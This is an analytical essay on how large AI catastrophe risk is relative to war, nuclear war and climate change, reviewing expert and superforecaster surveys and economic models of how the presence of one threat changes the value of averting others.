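Outside war, the AI incidents of 2026 have mostly damaged computer systems and the companies that depend on them. The break-in at Hugging Face is the best known. At a Senate hearing in March, Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, presented a case from August 2025 as a sign of what was coming. Extortionists had used an AI tool to steal data from government bodies, hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions in several countries, and demanded money.

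Death counts leave out most of the harm from such attacks. A hospital that loses its records may have to send patients elsewhere, and a victim of identity theft may spend months trying to recover an account. AXA's experts reported that generative AI was already making fraud and identity theft more sophisticated, but AI's contribution is hard to separate because cybercrime would be a serious problem without it. The US agencies estimate that North Korean hackers steal at least $1 billion a year through cryptocurrency heists and other crimes. In March 2026, a group linked to Iran claimed to have erased 200,000 systems at an American medical technology company. The agencies did not attribute either the thefts or the claimed attack to AI.

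### Smaller AI harms and AI catastrophe

The argument that nearer threats should come first gives no reason to delay action on smaller AI harms. Biased decisions, fraud and cyberattacks that use AI are already happening, as are wars and floods. War is still far more dangerous, at least in deaths, but that doesn't make it nearer in time.

The surveys fit this fairly well. People who ranked AI low as a threat over the next two years ranked misinformation and cyber insecurity near the top. The US agencies did not forecast an AI disaster in the coming year, but they asked for mitigation from the start. Neither judgment requires believing that AI is about to overtake war as a threat.

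An AI catastrophe has not happened, and there is no evidence in the record that one is close. War therefore looks like the nearer threat, but this claim often compares events of very different sizes. The wars of 2024 killed roughly one person in 62,000. A war that killed a tenth of humanity would kill about 6,000 times as many people, and no such war has ever taken place. It would be fairer to compare an AI catastrophe with nuclear war or extreme warming, and present wars with present AI harms.

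Nuclear war could come soonest, because the weapons already exist and their owners could use them tomorrow. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's AI systems lack the abilities they would need to permanently take control from people. Extreme warming takes decades of further emissions. An AI catastrophe might come before or after the worst of climate change, depending on how quickly AI develops.

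None of the three surveys can settle that last question. "Adverse outcomes of AI" covers everything from a biased hiring program to extinction, and a respondent who expects high unemployment by 2036 gives the same high score as one who expects humanity to lose control. AXA's results suggest that many people had jobs, bias and data in mind. The rise from 30th to fifth is therefore weak evidence of when, or whether, respondents expected a catastrophe.

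## How large experts think the AI risk is, and how far they agree

Since 2022, several research groups have asked specialists for the probabilities that the surveys of global risks leave out. Their estimates for the worst outcomes from AI range from about one in a thousand to more than one in two.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute asks its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) new questions about AI every month. The panel's members, who stay the same from month to month, are AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The ninth round, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, was about serious harm.

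The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports estimates of the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62%, the public at 35%, and the median superforecaster, from the group with the best forecasting records, at 70%.

Experts and superforecasters agreed that if such an event happens, there is a one-in-four chance it comes by 2031 and an even chance it comes by 2035. Multiplying by the experts' 62% chance that it happens at all gives about a 16% chance by 2031 and 31% by 2035, or a hazard rate of roughly 3% to 5% a year. They most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an AI error in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. They expected transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often.

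The AI-assisted American strike on an Iranian school was arguably already an event of this size. The panel answered more than two months later and still treated such an event as uncertain, so its members presumably did not count an attack that human commanders had ordered.

The institute also asked about a global catastrophe, which it defines as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. It asked for separate forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

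| By the end of | Chance of an AI catastrophe, slow progress | Chance of an AI catastrophe, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are the median expert's figures. The institute says the scenarios differ roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the difference for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

The catastrophe is much less likely than the smaller event but has a far larger expected loss. A 62% chance of 50 deaths is an expected loss of 31 deaths, while a 2% chance of 800 million deaths is an expected loss of 16 million.

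In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, compared with 10% for AI, and attributed about 67% of the total risk to AI. In the slow scenario AI's share was roughly 30%. If AI's 2% is 30% of the total, the total is just under 7%. That leaves about 5% for nuclear war, pandemics and every other threat combined, whether AI progress is slow or rapid. (This is only approximate, because the institute calculated the share for each expert and then took the median.)

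So whether AI outranks the other threats depends heavily on how fast it develops. If someone thinks only these two scenarios are possible and gives the rapid one a 3/8 chance, their overall estimate for AI is 3/8 × 10% + 5/8 × 2% = 5%, the same as for all the other threats combined. Anyone who thinks rapid progress is more likely than that would put AI above the others combined. The panel may be moving that way. In spring 2026, both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a bigger impact than they had expected nine months earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

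The experts' reasons partly explain why they gave AI different shares of the risk. Those who gave it a large share argued that AI is becoming part of every route to catastrophe, so a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Others treated war and disease as substantial dangers in their own right. The experts therefore disagree partly about whether to count an AI-assisted pandemic as an AI risk or a disease risk.

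The panel also expected harms other than deaths. The median expert thought that if progress is rapid, there is a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. The 10% figure for catastrophe does not include such harms.

The institute's summary of the ninth round gives medians, which do not show how far apart the forecasters were. Earlier rounds give some idea of the spread. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 277 experts (63 computer scientists, 57 people in industry, 60 economists and 97 people at policy think tanks), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all questions, about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between people.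 A median of 10% could therefore hide many experts who would say 1% and many who would say 30%.

### The MIT Delphi study

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked experts which AI risks are worst, not how AI compares with war or disease. They ran three rounds in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), and gave probabilities only for risks within their own expertise.

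The experts divided their probability for each of 24 risks among five levels of severity. "Catastrophic", the highest, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of financial loss, or damage to society on a similar scale. MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* lists ten kinds of harm, including a total surveillance state and the worldwide collapse of democracy. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts had to use the highest level that any of those harms reached. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would therefore count as catastrophic.

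They did this for two scenarios. Under business as usual, organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts. These are the results for the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by late 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
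|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which show how precisely the study measured the average answer. Individual experts' answers varied much more widely than these ranges.

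Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe. With mitigations, five did, but none of the 24 fell below 5%. Adding these percentages would greatly exaggerate the danger, because one disaster could count under several risks. For example, an AI that helps someone make a pathogen fits the top two rows.

The drop in risk between the two scenarios matters more for deciding whether a policy is warranted than the total in either one. The experts thought that practical measures would cut the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by nearly half. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the measures vague, so one expert may have imagined a voluntary code and another a licensing system. The study also doesn't estimate what the measures would cost. Its results are a reason to look for good measures, but they can't show that any particular one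 is worth its cost.

### Why the two sets of figures are not comparable

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues gives a 21.5% chance of catastrophe within five years, far above the panel's 1% by 2030, even with rapid progress. Most of the difference comes from how they define "catastrophe". The panel counts only events that kill more than 800 million people, while the Delphi study sets the threshold at one million deaths and also counts financial or social harm. An AI-designed disease that killed ten million people would be a catastrophe in the Delphi study but one of the smaller events on the panel's scale.

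Saeri and colleagues make this point themselves. In forecasting tournaments that used the threshold of 800 million deaths, estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%.

The threshold does not fully explain the difference between the estimates. The panel's smaller event requires only 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, so it should be more likely than most of what the Delphi study counts as catastrophic. Yet the panel's forecasts imply a chance of about 16% by 2031, while the Delphi experts gave more than 20% to each of two risks by late 2030.

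The social harms probably account for part of this gap, since a surveillance state could do harm without killing 50 people. Another part comes from the institute reporting medians while the Delphi study reports means, which a few very high answers can raise a lot. If nine people say 5% and one says 95%, the median is 5% but the mean is 14%. The Delphi experts also judged the risks they work on, and people who study a danger may think it larger than others do, either because they know more about it or because they chose the subject out of concern.

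### AI beside nuclear war and engineered diseases in 2022

The institute's forecasts of AI catastrophe began with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT was released. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats tried to persuade one another and then forecast the chance of each disaster by 2100. A catastrophe again meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

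| Threat | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts in the field | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |

The superforecasters rated nuclear war the most likely of these three risks to cause a catastrophe, but AI the most likely to cause extinction. The experts rated AI the most likely to cause either. This supports the argument that the case for ranking AI highest depends on irreversible harm. By the experts' estimates, about one in four AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with one in fifteen nuclear catastrophes.

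The two groups also disagreed more about the chance of a catastrophe from AI than from any other threat. The experts' estimate was almost six times the superforecasters', compared with twice for nuclear war. A government would have worried more about AI than nuclear war if it trusted the experts, and less if it trusted the superforecasters.

The superforecasters' 2.1% in 2022 is almost the same as the 2% that experts gave for slow progress in 2026, and the AI experts' 12% is close to the 10% for rapid progress. The 2022 groups may have disagreed mostly about how fast AI would develop, but different people took part in 2026 and the match could be a coincidence.

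A follow-up study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, suggests that the disagreement goes deeper. Twenty-two people who strongly disagreed about AI worked together in 2023 to find out why. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%, about 170 times lower.

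The two groups looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would change their minds. Learning the answer to one of the best questions would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap, and neither side moved much towards the other. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were closer. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would do severe harm, such as a large fall in population or very low well-being. Much of their dispute was therefore about whether the danger would come this century.

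RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), which followed from a 2022 act of Congress, compared AI with nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts. Geologists can use the remains of past eruptions to estimate how often supervolcanoes erupt, but there is no such record for AI.

### What AI researchers answered

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed many more people. It has written four times since 2016 to researchers who have published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It released the latest results in September 2026, but the researchers had answered in December 2024 (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, a 2026 news article from the Hungarian outlet Portfolio).

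AI Impacts asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across this question and two variants of it, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

This 10% and the panel's 10% measure different things. The question has no end date and includes a permanent loss of control, which people could survive, whereas the panel counts only deaths by 2100.

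The median had doubled from 5% in 2023, but the change in opinion was probably smaller than that suggests. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to give round numbers, so if many answers are 5% or 10%, a few more people choosing 10% can move the median from 5% to 10%.

The researchers also disagreed widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, re-examined the 1,321 answers to the main question in 2023 and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. The figures of 5% or 10% given for AI researchers therefore describe the middle of a very divided group.

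The experts surveyed agreed much more about other dangers. Over the next thirty years, 83% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes, and 77% said the same about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69% and 72% said so about authoritarian control of populations, inequality, and dangerous groups getting powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Fewer than half said so about powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. A researcher could give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about deepfakes because they are certain.

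### Who answers, and how the question is put

AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, and about one in ten people replied. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results exaggerate the field's concern. But the 1,489 people who answered the question gave an average of 18.2%, so even if everyone else invited would have put the risk at zero, the overall mean would still be about 1.4%. That assumption is far too cautious, and most people would want to reduce even a 1.4% risk.

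There is little sign of so strong a bias. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that most groups responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates. The AI Impacts *FAQ* on its methods adds that nearly all respondents received the extinction questions, so worried people could not opt in to them. The sample may even be biased the other way, because researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented. Those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found its names.

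Selection was a more obvious problem in the 2022 tournament, and may partly explain why the experts gave higher figures than the superforecasters. Among the experts, 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. About half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

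Individual statements are the most selective of all. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several from September 2026. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if governments do not regulate AI and companies do not slow down together. Irving also appears in a series of video interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts and that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview. Such interviews show that some well-informed people are very worried, but not how many.

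The wording of a question can matter even more. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about extinction, the median answer was 5% with one phrasing and 1 in 15 million with another, about 750,000 times lower. Most people have no practice distinguishing tiny probabilities from small ones.

Specialists' forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave this an even chance of happening by 2042. When it asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the even-chance date was 2098. A machine that can do every task could presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap is hard to justify. The researchers' forecasts of extinction deserve some of the same caution.

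Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises AI Impacts for asking about extinction in a way that promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. The criticism has some merit, because people who have never thought about the subject may be reluctant to answer zero once a researcher has asked. Random mistakes also tend to push small estimates up, since someone who would say 0.1% after careful thought may carelessly answer 5%, but cannot err as far in the other direction. But a survey has to mention extinction to measure what people think about it, and the panel's figures for the slow scenario show that experts will give very low numbers when a question makes the conditions clear.

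Chatbots' estimates of the risk are not independent of human ones. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. About a fifth of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. The models probably learned the number from the same human estimates, but without the disagreement among them, so someone who asks several models may wrongly conclude that there is a consensus.

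### Opinions after the summer of 2026

AI Impacts, the institute's panel and the Delphi study all collected their answers before the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Some researchers have become more worried since. Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (IBTimes Australia, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026).

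The news website Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 30% found it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% found it somewhat plausible, and 8% found it not at all plausible. Yet nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 29% expected it to be bad. With so few respondents, these percentages could easily be off by ten points, and the plausibility ratings can't be read as probabilities.

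### What experts agree on, and the comparison with climate change

Experts broadly agree that AI is likely to do serious damage. The median expert and the median superforecaster both think it is more likely than not that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. They also agree that faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely, because it gives governments and societies less time to adapt. In the AI Impacts survey, 72% of researchers wanted more research on AI safety.

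The Delphi experts largely agreed about who should act. For most of the 24 risks, they assigned the most responsibility to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI. They considered users and the public the most vulnerable but did not hold them mainly responsible.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, covers dangers from biased algorithms to loss of control. It finds that people cannot permanently lose control to today's systems, but experts disagree about when, if ever, they could lose it to a later one.

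They agree that there is a risk but disagree about how fast AI should develop. AI Impacts asked researchers which pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

Experts overwhelmingly agree that humans are warming the planet, and people sometimes contrast this consensus with expert views on AI risk. In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change called human influence on the warming unequivocal. But the climate consensus is about the cause of something that has already happened. Scientists have measured the rise in temperature and in carbon dioxide, and can test other explanations. If a brighter sun were responsible, for example, the upper atmosphere should have warmed along with the surface, but it has cooled.

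Nobody can test an AI catastrophe in this way before it happens. The closest equivalent in AI is the evidence on harms that have already occurred, such as the algorithm that gave Black patients less care, and experts disagree much less about those. Climate scientists also have no comparable consensus on forecasts of extreme warming or the collapse of civilisation, which are their field's closest equivalent to an AI catastrophe.

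Even so, experts disagree far more about AI risk than about warming. Climate scientists put the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 2.5–4°C, a range whose top is less than twice its bottom. The two groups in the institute's 2023 study differed by a factor of 170 in their estimates of AI risk. A government can plan for 2.5–4°C far more precisely than for a risk between 0.12% and 20%. Bengio also says that AI may leave less time to respond than the decades climate change allowed. If he is right, governments cannot wait for forecasts of AI risk to become as precise as those of warming.

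### Disagreement and low risk

This disagreement is evidence that the risk is uncertain, not that it is low enough to ignore. If a government thinks the concerned group's 20% and the sceptics' 0.12% are equally likely to be right, its own estimate should be their average, about 10%. If it thinks the sceptics are nine times as likely to be right, its estimate should still be about 2%. The estimate would fall below 1% only if the government gave the concerned group less than a one-in-twenty chance of being right.

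Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, because the highest estimate has too much influence on a simple average. For the same two groups, this method (the square root of the product of their odds) gives a probability of about 1.7%. That is much lower than the simple average of 10%, but still 14 times the sceptics' figure.

Disagreement among experts does not make a high estimate right. If the concerned group has made a basic mistake, averaging its estimates with others' carries that mistake into the result. A government should examine the reasons behind the estimates, and it can give little weight to a side whose reasons it finds bad.

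Some low forecasts also depend on governments taking action. In the institute's panel, several people doubted that a catastrophe would reach 10% of humanity because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws first. The median expert saw an even chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A government that used such forecasts as a reason not to pass protective laws would remove one of the reasons the forecasts were low.

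The sceptics' figure does not rule out spending on AI safety either. Spread evenly over the rest of the century, 0.12% is about one in 6,400 per decade. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, $10 billion of AI safety work would be justified if it reduced the risk by about a tenth of that amount. A sceptic could reasonably doubt that the money would achieve even this, but that would be an objection to the measures rather than to the size of the risk.

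## Whether a larger threat changes the value of reducing a smaller one

A larger threat that would make people poorer makes protection against a smaller one more valuable, because poorer people find another loss harder to bear. But if the larger threat would kill people, protection against the smaller one becomes less valuable, because some of the people it saves would die anyway. Economists have worked out both effects, which are usually tiny for AI policies that cost little compared with the whole economy.

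### Two threats that each halve consumption

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) begins with a world where consumption (roughly, what people have to live on) is 1 today. Two catastrophes will certainly strike at a later date unless society averts them. Each would halve consumption, so together they would leave a quarter. To avert a catastrophe, society must give up a share of its consumption both today and at the later date.

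In this example, welfare is

−(1 / consumption today + 1 / consumption later)

The result is always negative, and a number closer to zero is better. A fall in consumption from 1 to 0.5 lowers welfare by one unit, and a further fall from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers it by two, so a loss does more damage to people who are already poor.

Society's willingness to pay is the largest share of consumption, *w*, that it would give up to remove a threat:

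- If only one catastrophe threatens, doing nothing gives −(1 + 2) = −3. Averting it gives −2/(1 − *w*), which equals −3 when *w* is 0.33.
- If both threaten, doing nothing gives −(1 + 4) = −5. Averting one of them gives −3/(1 − *w*), which equals −5 when *w* is 0.40.
- Averting both gives −2/(1 − *w*), where *w* is now the share paid for the two together. This equals −5 when *w* is 0.60.

The second catastrophe therefore raises the value of averting the first from 33% of consumption to 40%, but averting both is worth 60%, not 80%.

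Now suppose that each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption to avert. An ordinary cost-benefit test compares 35% with 40% and approves both measures, but society does best by averting only one:

| Society averts | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Once society has averted one catastrophe, only the other threat remains. Averting that one is then worth 33% of the remaining consumption, which is less than the 35% it costs. A measure that was worth taking while both threats remained is therefore no longer worth taking.

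Martin and Pindyck also give a more lopsided case, in which people are more averse to risk. Averting the larger threat is worth 60% of consumption and costs 20%, while averting the smaller one is worth 20% and costs 10%. If society averts the larger threat, averting the smaller one is worth only about 4%, which is less than it costs, so society should not avert it. This gives some support to the appeal to worse problems, but only if society actually removes the worse problem. As long as the larger threat remains, averting the smaller one is worth twice its cost.

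### When the largest threat is the wrong one to avert

When there are three threats, the best policy can be to avert the two smaller ones and leave the largest. In Martin and Pindyck's example, averting the large threat is worth 50% of consumption and costs 33%. Averting either small threat is worth 37.5% and costs 20%.

They convert each willingness to pay *w* into a benefit *B* = 1/(1 − *w*) − 1, and each cost *τ* into *K* = 1/(1 − *τ*) − 1. The large threat then has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, and each small one has a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25. To score a set of measures, they add up the benefits but multiply the costs:

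score = (1 + sum of the *B*s) / (product of the (1 + *K*)s)

Doing nothing scores 1, and a higher score is better.

| Society averts | Score |
|---|---|
| One small threat | 1.28 |
| The large threat | 1.33 |
| The large threat and one small one | 1.39 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| Both small threats | 1.41 |

Averting both small threats costs 36% of consumption (20%, and then 20% of the remaining 80%) and is worth about 55%. Averting the large one costs 33% and is worth 50%. Once the small threats have been averted, averting the large one is worth about 31%, which no longer justifies the 33% cost.

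A government that dealt with the worst threat first would miss the best answer. It would avert the large threat, then one small one, and stop at a score of 1.39 because averting the other small one too would lower the score. To be sure of the best choice, it has to compare combinations of measures. The best combination here leaves out the large threat because averting it is so expensive, so the example is no reason to neglect a large threat that society can reduce cheaply.

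### What the results assume

The direction of the effect depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly an additional dollar loses value as people get richer. At a value of 2, as in the first example, doubling a person's consumption cuts the value of the next dollar to a quarter. A looming catastrophe leaves less consumption for another to destroy, but it also makes each lost dollar matter more. If relative risk aversion is above 1, the greater value of each dollar outweighs the smaller loss. At exactly 1 the two effects cancel, and society can judge each threat by itself. Martin and Pindyck note that economists usually put the number between 2 and 5.

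In the full model, catastrophes strike independently and at random, at a known, constant rate, and the same kind can strike again. Each one permanently destroys some fraction of consumption, and society pays for protection through a permanent tax. These assumptions fit AI badly, since nobody knows the rate and it probably changes as the technology does. The model also covers measures that only reduce a risk. If relative risk aversion is 2 and removing a threat is worth 40% of consumption, halving its likelihood is worth 25%, which is more than half the value of removing it.

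Martin and Pindyck tried the model on seven real threats. AI was not among them, and they call their numbers rough.

| Threat | Cost of averting it | Value, risk aversion 2 | Avert? | Value, risk aversion 4 | Avert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 2% | 15.9% | Yes | 30.9% | Yes |
| Climate catastrophe | 4% | 4.8% | No | 18.0% | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 3% | 8.6% | Yes | 14.1% | Yes |
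| Bioterrorism | 3% | 4.7% | Yes | 7.9% | No |
| Floods | 2% | 6.1% | Yes | 9.6% | Yes |
| Storms | 2% | 5.1% | Yes | 8.2% | No |
| Earthquakes | 1% | 1.1% | No | 2.0% | No |

Each measure is worth more than it costs on its own, yet society should take only five of them if its risk aversion is 2, and four if it is 4. Averting climate catastrophe is included only at 4, because people who are more averse to risk care more about rare but very severe losses. The choice of measures also depends on some very uncertain costs. For climate, Martin and Pindyck doubled a middling estimate of the cost of complying with the Kyoto Protocol.

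### Which AI policies are small

The ordinary cost-benefit test still works when measures are small relative to the economy and there are not too many of them. A measure that costs a millionth of consumption leaves people about as rich as before, so it hardly changes the value of any other measure.

Americans consumed about $56,000 each in 2023, or roughly $18.5 trillion in total, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). The hypothetical $10 million rule on cloned voices would cost about one part in 1.8 million of that total, and the $15 million budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation is about one part in 1.2 million. Shulman and Thornley's programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters would cost up to $40 billion a year, which is still only about 0.2%. The measures in Martin and Pindyck's table each cost between 1%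 and 4% of consumption, or roughly $185 billion to $740 billion a year.

Many small measures can together cost as much as a large one. Martin and Pindyck imagine many identical threats, where averting each one costs 1.5% of consumption and is worth 2%. Society should avert 17 of them if its risk aversion is 2, but only six if it is 4. The 17 measures would together take about 23% of consumption. If each measure were a thousand times smaller, costing about $280 million a year, society could adopt roughly 17,000 before it reached a similar limit. No government has close to that many AI rules of that size.

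A larger threat also changes the value of a small measure if people pay for the measure now but benefit later, when the threat may have made them poorer. If the rule on cloned voices prevents fraud in the same year that banks pay for it, people are equally rich when they pay and when they benefit, so the rule is worth three times its cost whether they expect to be rich or poor in 2050.

### Jones's estimate for extinction from AI

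AI policy would no longer be a small expense if governments followed Jones. He asks how much the United States should spend to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone, and his main estimate counts only people alive today. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, which implies that removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the annual GDP per person of about $85,000.

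Jones then has to assume how much the spending would reduce the risk. In his baseline, there is a 1% chance of extinction in about ten years, and spending could lower it to 0.5% at best. Spending a year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction, lowering the risk to 0.75%. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP, or about $4.4 trillion, every year for ten years, which would cut the risk to 0.67%.

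He also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in a third of the runs.

Spending is worthwhile in his model only if the product of three numbers is greater than one: the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, the number of years available, and the value of the removable risk measured in years of GDP. In the baseline, the product is about 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the chance of extinction were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be 0.3, and the best policy would be to spend nothing, because even the first dollar would achieve too little at the assumed effectiveness. A particular measure that works much better than assumed could still be worthwhile.

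The effectiveness figures are guesses, and Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was. The $10 million value of a life is also open to question here because it is based on small risks. Martin and Pindyck (2019) point out in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* that it doesn't show what people would pay to avoid a large chance of death. Multiplied by a country's population, it can easily exceed the country's GDP for the next 40 years.

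At this level of spending, a government could no longer judge AI separately from other threats. If nuclear war and engineered pandemics each also justified spending 15.8% of income, the three programmes together would take about 40% (1 − 0.842³). The government would then have to compare combinations of programmes, as in Martin and Pindyck's three-threat example.

### Threats that kill everyone

Extinction leaves nobody to be poorer, so it needs a different calculation. Suppose two independent threats could each cause extinction, with probabilities *p* and *q*. Humanity survives both with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). If a measure removes the first threat, the chance of survival rises to 1 − *q*. The gain is

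(1 − *q*) − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = *p*(1 − *q*)

If *p* is 2%, removing the first threat raises the chance of survival by 1.98 percentage points when *q* is 1%, by 1 point when *q* is 50%, and by 0.2 points when *q* is 90%. A larger fatal threat lowers the value of removing a smaller one, but eliminates it only when *q* is 100%, meaning the larger threat is certain to kill everyone.

Toby Ord estimates the existential risk over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. If both meant extinction and were independent, the AI risk would lower the value of removing the nuclear risk by a tenth, while the nuclear risk would lower the value of removing the AI risk by a thousandth. Someone who accepts these figures and ranks AI first would therefore still have 90% as much reason to prevent nuclear extinction as they would if AI posed no risk.

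Delaying extinction has value even if extinction is certain. If one threat would kill everyone in 2030 and another in 2080, removing the first gives people fifty more years. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* makes a related point about what it calls the "argument of dominant risk", which holds that a new man-made danger is acceptable if it is smaller than the dangers people already face. The paper questions why one risk, however high, should justify taking another that people could easily avoid. It notes that anyone alive today is very likely to die within 120 years from natural causes alone. Few people would accept that as a reason to drive without a seat belt.

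The chance of extinction would have to be very high to change the decision about a policy on smaller AI risks. If there were a 50% chance that everyone would die before the rule on cloned voices had any effect, the rule's expected benefit would fall from $30 million to $15 million, which is still more than its $10 million cost.

### Competing causes of death

Health economists face a similar problem, because someone who avoids one disease may die of another. Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin (1999), in *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks*, argue that governments may seriously underestimate the benefits of programmes such as measles vaccination and malaria prevention if they count only deaths from the target disease. The reason, according to Dow, Holmes and colleagues' *Death, Tetanus, and Aerobics*, is that people have more incentive to prevent one cause of death when they are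 more likely to survive the others. A vaccination programme can therefore encourage people to look after their health in other ways.

The formula for extinction gives the same result. Removing a 2% threat adds 1 percentage point to the chance of survival when *q* is 50%, and 1.8 points when *q* is 10%. Progress against a larger fatal threat therefore makes work on a smaller one more worthwhile, whereas in Martin and Pindyck's consumption model it makes such work less worthwhile. A government that reduces the risk of nuclear extinction has more reason to reduce the risk of extinction from AI.

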